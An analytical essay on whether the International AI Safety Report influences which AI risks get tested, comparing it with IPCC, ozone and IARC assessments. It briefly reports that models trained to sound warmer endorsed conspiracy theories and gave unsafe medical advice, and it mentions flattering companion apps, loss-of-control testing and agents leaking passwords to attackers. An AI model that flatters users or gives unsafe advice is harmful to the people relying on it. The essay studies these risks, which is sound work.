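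In controlled trials, researchers give some workers an AI tool and compare their output with that of workers who don't have it. In most experiments in real workplaces, productivity rose by 15–30%. These trials give good evidence about how fast people work with the tool, but not about what happens to their jobs.

Risks to human autonomy are partly traceable because researchers can study the people who use a particular app. A measurable task is harder to find because researchers have not agreed on how to define autonomy in people's interactions with AI, and a loss of skill or growing dependence may take months to appear. A developer could act on a bad result, for example by making a companion app less flattering, but most of the evidence arrives after release.

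Developers can still find some warning signs before release if they test for the right ones. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who relied on those scores would have missed the problem. A test designed for these errors could have found it before release.

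Measuring the effects on users requires studies of people. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after their clinics introduced AI support. Testing the doctors without the tool made sense, because the tool could have hidden the decline. But a comparison over time can't rule out that other changes in the clinics caused it. A randomised experiment with 2,784 people gives firmer evidence on a narrower question. It found that participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

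Companies have the best data on long-term use. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, but outsiders have little access to the conversations behind such figures. Bengio and colleagues consider this one of the main obstacles to independent research. For this risk, access to data may be more useful than another benchmark.

### Whether the categories steer testers

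The 2026 edition removed most systemic risks and gives about half of its risk pages to malicious use. If this emphasis influences testing, malicious-use risks should have more tests than equally testable risks in other categories.

The evidence mostly favours a simpler explanation, that testers focus on the risks they can test. The International AI Safety Report classes loss of control as a malfunction, yet institutes test for it extensively. Manipulation is classed as malicious use, but only 642 of the questions that Prandi and colleagues counted were directly about it. Yu and colleagues observe that the prompts in current benchmarks are mostly "optimized for ease of measurement". Li and colleagues found an emphasis on outside threats, which also fits this explanation, because it is easier to check whether an agent sent a password to an attacker than whether it has goals of its own.

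The safety report could not have guided the design of TruthfulQA, MACHIAVELLI or HarmBench, because all three benchmarks came out before its interim edition of May 2024. HarmBench, the newest, came out that February. Yu and colleagues seem to give the report a larger role, since they describe it as one of several catalogues of harms and write that benchmarks including all three were "guided by these". Other catalogues may have guided the benchmarks' designers.

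However, testability doesn't explain why companies stop publishing evaluations they already know how to do. Developers once reported environmental impact fairly regularly. In the data from Reuel and colleagues, the average score for this was 0.79 in the last quarter of 2024 and between 0.18 and 0.27 in the first three quarters of 2025. The first full edition of the safety report, which had a long section on the environment, came out in January 2025. Each quarter covers only 11 to 22 models from different companies, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but there is no sign that the section encouraged companies to report more.

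Interviews with ten people from AI developers suggest that incentives explain much of the difference in testing. One told Reuel and colleagues that social impact evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. An interviewee also mentioned the political climate as a reason to downplay bias. Companies test heavily for toxic content, which is comparatively easy to measure and embarrassing if it becomes public. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the motives fit the published reports better than ease of testing alone does.

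Researchers' specialisms may also affect which risks get tested. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers focused more on injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers on anticipating risks from new capabilities. A language model classified about 95% of the papers as barely engaging with the other field. An institute that hires mainly from AI safety may therefore have few people who have studied discrimination. However, the study counted papers, not tests, and its safety sample came partly from selected laboratories and researchers.

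### Whether a list can lead to new tests

Those who think the report influences testing can reply that risks can become easier to test, since researchers had to invent the existing tests too. A prominent list of neglected risks could persuade funders to pay for the missing tests. The report might then affect testing several years later, and the current distribution of tests would be weak evidence about its influence.

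In one case outside the safety report, a list of risks led to a benchmark. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes how AIR, a classification of 314 types of risk based on the language of regulations and policies, became the basis for a set of tests called AIR-Bench. The list clearly determined what the tests covered. But AIR-Bench tests models on their own, not the organisations and settings in which people use them, so it extends testing where testing was already fairly easy. The case is not evidence that a list can overcome the difficulties of testing for risks involving jobs or autonomy, or that it can attract money.

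The British institute's grants for "systemic AI safety" come closer to showing that the report directed money, although the institute was already interested in societal impacts. Prandi and colleagues propose a more direct route, in which the EU's AI Office would issue targeted calls for new evaluation methods based on the gaps they found. A call that cited a gap in the safety report as its reason would be much better evidence of the report's influence on funding.

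For labour markets, such a call might not produce a test. Bengio and colleagues note that data on AI adoption by occupation is scarce, particularly outside the United States, and that little research has examined which new jobs AI creates. A funder who wanted to fill these gaps would probably pay for surveys of companies and workers, which none of the benchmark counts would include.

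## What other scientific assessments have achieved

Scientific assessments in other fields have changed what researchers study and what governments regulate, though not reliably. The IPCC's climate reports, the ozone assessments under the Montreal Protocol, and the cancer classifications of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) are useful comparisons with the International AI Safety Report because they choose and sort their subjects differently.

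### Climate, ozone and cancer

Governments help set the scope of each IPCC report and nominate experts. A bureau then selects the authors for their expertise while balancing regions, genders, institutions and disciplines, as Bommasani explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). The authors are split into three working groups. The first covers the physical science of climate change, the second covers its impacts and how societies can adapt, and the third covers ways to limit it. The groups are organized by expertise, so a danger such as drought can appear in all three.

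Representatives of 195 governments approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford Martin's AI Governance Initiative, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argue that the political support from this process helps the findings get into national and international policies.

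One IPCC report changed research before it was written. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, governments invited the IPCC to write a report on global warming of 1.5 °C. Many existing climate simulations were poorly suited to showing how such a world would differ from one that was 2 °C warmer, so a group of climate scientists designed new simulations, called HAPPI, to compare the two. When they described the project in 2017, they gave the planned report as their reason. Without the governments' request, they would probably have run different simulations.

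The governments at Bletchley asked for a summary of existing research, which gave testers less reason to produce anything new. The closest parallel to what other scientific assessments have achieved is the new scenarios and forecasts in the report's 2026 edition, but these are not tests of models.

Climate assessments have also had little effect in some places. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) introduces a case study by Frank Biermann, who asked why global reports on the climate and biodiversity mattered far less in India than in richer countries. In another of its cases, projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawaii, although they contributed to longer-term changes.

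The ozone assessments get their subjects from a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its Article 6 requires member countries to review those limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. Separate panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of substitutes. This division suits decisions about whether to ban a chemical, which require all three kinds of information.

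The original treaty would only have halved the use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals. In 1989, the panels concluded that chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising under those limits, and the following year the member countries agreed to end CFC production by 2000. DuPont, the largest producer, had already announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and several governments already wanted a complete phase-out, so the assessment was not the only cause. Still, the treaty required governments to consider the panels' findings on a fixed schedule.

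IARC, which is part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances and exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. An advisory group recommends which ones to evaluate, giving priority to those that people encounter and that may cause cancer. Experts then decide whether each one is carcinogenic, probably carcinogenic, possibly carcinogenic or not classifiable. These categories do not rank the size of the danger. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in the top category because the evidence is strong for both, although smoking causes far more cancer.

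In 2015, IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. State law requires California to list substances that IARC identifies as causing cancer, so it listed glyphosate in 2017. Federal courts later blocked the cancer warnings that would have followed. The European Food Safety Authority had meanwhile concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, and the EU renewed its approval. The IARC classification changed the rules in California but not in the EU, mainly because Californian law required officials to act on it.

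### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

Clark, Mitchell and Cash wrote the opening chapter of *Global Environmental Assessments*, a 2006 book that they edited with Nancy Dickson. The book's case studies range from climate negotiations to farmers in Zimbabwe who did or did not use rainfall forecasts when planting. Clark and colleagues found that good science was not enough to give an assessment influence. The people who might use it also had to see it in three ways:

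- as salient, meaning relevant to the decisions they have to make
- as credible, meaning that they trust the facts and methods
- as legitimate, meaning that they think the process was fair and took account of their concerns

All three seemed necessary, but even together they did not guarantee influence. Users judge them for themselves, so the same assessment can be credible to one ministry and irrelevant to another. The three can also conflict. For example, adding government representatives may make a process seem fairer but make the science look political. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues add that rules about who participates and what the assessment covers can help balance the three.

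The evidence for this is suggestive. The researchers developed their ideas from the cases and wrote that they were exploring propositions rather than testing hypotheses. It is also easy to call an assessment salient after learning that somebody used it.

For testers, relevance is the weakest of the three in the AI report. A team planning its next evaluation needs to know which tasks to write, how much computing power to allow and what score would be alarming. The report reviews published work on such questions but does not recommend tests, and its evidence is months old by the time it is published. It was more relevant to the EU code's drafters, who used the interim edition as one check on their list of risks.

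Clark and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that an assessment's influence depends on what other information its audience has. UK AISI has its own test results and regular contact with developers, so the report has a lot of competition there. A ministry with no laboratory has fewer other sources, which is another reason to look for the report's influence in countries that began testing late.

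Credibility is probably the report's greatest strength. Bommasani calls it the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, and Pouget and colleagues, in a Carnegie paper, judged the interim edition the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. But much of this praise comes from people close to the report. Bommasani has been one of its writers, and Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. Praise from a testing team that had no part in the report would be stronger evidence.

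The report also accepts sources that have not been peer reviewed. Bommasani explains that the writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limitations. This is reasonable in a field where important work often appears outside journals, but it means readers have to rely more on the writers' judgement.

The evidence on legitimacy is mixed. Pouget and colleagues noted that the countries involved in the interim edition were largely high-income and that the UK had set the procedures alone. Ireland's representative recorded a concern that the tone was "excessively negative". The panel for the 2026 edition included nominees from Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, among others. All ten members of the Network of testing institutes except the United States had a nominee on it. The process should therefore seem reasonably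 fair to most of the governments that test AI models, although having a nominee is only indirect evidence of what their testers think.

Clark and colleagues also report in the 2006 book that they began by studying assessment reports and concluded halfway through that they should have been studying the process, meaning the meetings, arguments and reviews before and after publication. Geden (2025) describes something similar at the IPCC, where hundreds of scientists develop a shared understanding through their discussions. Social scientists have called the IPCC's practices "de facto governance" because they can quietly steer what researchers study. If the AI report steers testers in this way, the effect would come partly from UK AISI's work as secretariat and from companies' comments on drafts, and it would appear in few citations.

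This broader idea of influence is more realistic but harder to disprove, since almost any change in a field might owe something to a few conversations. Booth, a TIME journalist, reports that Bengio thinks opinion and theory drove the debate about AI risk in late 2023 and that "a much more mature discussion" is now starting. He may be right, but thousands of new studies, several serious incidents and three years of testing would also have matured the discussion. In the 2006 book, Stacy VanDeveer attributes the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe mostly to political changes there, and only a little to changes in the assessments.

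### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

Pouget and colleagues argued in August 2024 that no single body could produce an AI assessment that was fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, because broad participation slows the work and a wide range of subjects gives governments more to disagree about. They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would lead a broad report on benefits and risks over several years, which governments and scientists would write together, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would have little say in the text.

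Pouget and colleagues also considered UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, which lets governments comment on drafts but not approve them. This is close to how the AI report works. They thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. They also considered IPBES, the UN's biodiversity platform, which accepts government reports and other sources that have not been peer reviewed. A 2019 review found that IPBES needed to do more to reach important users and feed into policy, so accepting more kinds of evidence had not solved the problem of relevance.

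The paper compared three possible permanent hosts for the narrower report: the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, an organisation of scientific bodies. The institutes had the right expertise and contacts with industry, but they were new and represented few countries. They would also be assessing evidence they had partly produced. If they hosted the report, it would probably be more relevant to testers but less independent of them, and it would be even harder to tell whether the report had influenced the testers or the reverse.

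Two reports now exist, but not as proposed. The members of the UN's scientific panel serve independently of governments, so neither report has line-by-line government approval like the IPCC's. UK AISI still hosts the secretariat of the narrower report. Pouget and colleagues favoured sharing experts between the two reports but warned that if they were too closely connected, one report's problems could spread to the other. Bengio now chairs one and co-chairs the other, which makes coordination easier but also increases that risk.

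Bommasani sees a different gap. The AI report summarises evidence well, but when he wrote the paper, he thought no established body got scientists to agree on what the evidence means. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, take on this task and borrow IPCC practices such as extended discussion and standard terms for degrees of likelihood. Agreement on how much uplift is dangerous, for example, could help testers. However, NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies, a conflict of interest that Bommasani considers manageable.

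*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop liked the idea of a central body that would compare independent models of AI risk, as the IPCC does for climate models. They also worried about political pressure, because they believed that governments with an interest in low estimates had been able to influence the IPCC and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. Pouget and colleagues say only that critics have accused the IPCC of excessive optimism. AI developers would have similar reasons to want low estimates, and if they influenced the estimates, a testing institute that relied on them might test too little.

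### Where the comparison fails

AI changes much faster than the climate or the ozone layer. An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, and several generations of AI models would be replaced in that time. The UN has also been slow. Its AI advisory body started work in 2023, but the General Assembly only created the scientific panel in August 2025, after negotiations that The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes as arduous. The panel's first report came out almost a year later. Bengio's team produced its interim edition in only six months.

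One reply to this objection is to publish faster, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also plans short briefs on fast-moving issues. A better reply is that what gets tested changes more slowly than the results. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control have been on official lists since 2023, so an annual report can be out of date on what models can do and still be useful for deciding what to test. But because these lists change slowly, the report has fewer chances to add something new to them.

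Traditional scientific assessments mostly use peer-reviewed research and government data, but companies hold much of the important evidence on AI, including many test results and almost all data on how people use their models. Nobody outside the company can detect a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. The ozone treaty was easier to check, because scientists can measure gases in the air without help from the producers. In 2018, they reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no new production.

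Assessment is still possible when companies hold the evidence. The ozone panels on substitutes included industry engineers, who knew which replacements worked. In the glyphosate case, the European assessors used manufacturers' unpublished studies, which IARC did not consider because it relies on public evidence. These studies gave the European assessors more data but made their conclusion harder for outsiders to check. Pouget and colleagues propose that trusted intermediaries collect companies' data, remove confidential details and pass on the rest, and they think AI safety institutes could do this. This would help the report's writers more than the institutes, which already see some of the data.

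No treaty body has to respond to the AI report. The ozone panels report to countries that can change binding limits, and climate negotiators use the IPCC's findings. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the UN's Global Dialogue, which discusses the UN panel's findings rather than those of Bengio's team. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the EU's representative at the first meeting stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline, while the American adviser emphasised adoption and economic growth.

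An assessment can have influence without a treaty. Pouget and colleagues mention the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned. The UN used it in its own work without any formal arrangement. IARC's classifications have no treaty behind them either, but a California state law gave them legal consequences. A government could do something similar for AI by requiring its testing institute to respond to each new edition of the International AI Safety Report and explain which risks it will not test for. That would be safer than requiring a test for every risk in the report, because Bengio and colleagues don't intend their list to rank dangers, just as IARC doesn't intend its groups to.
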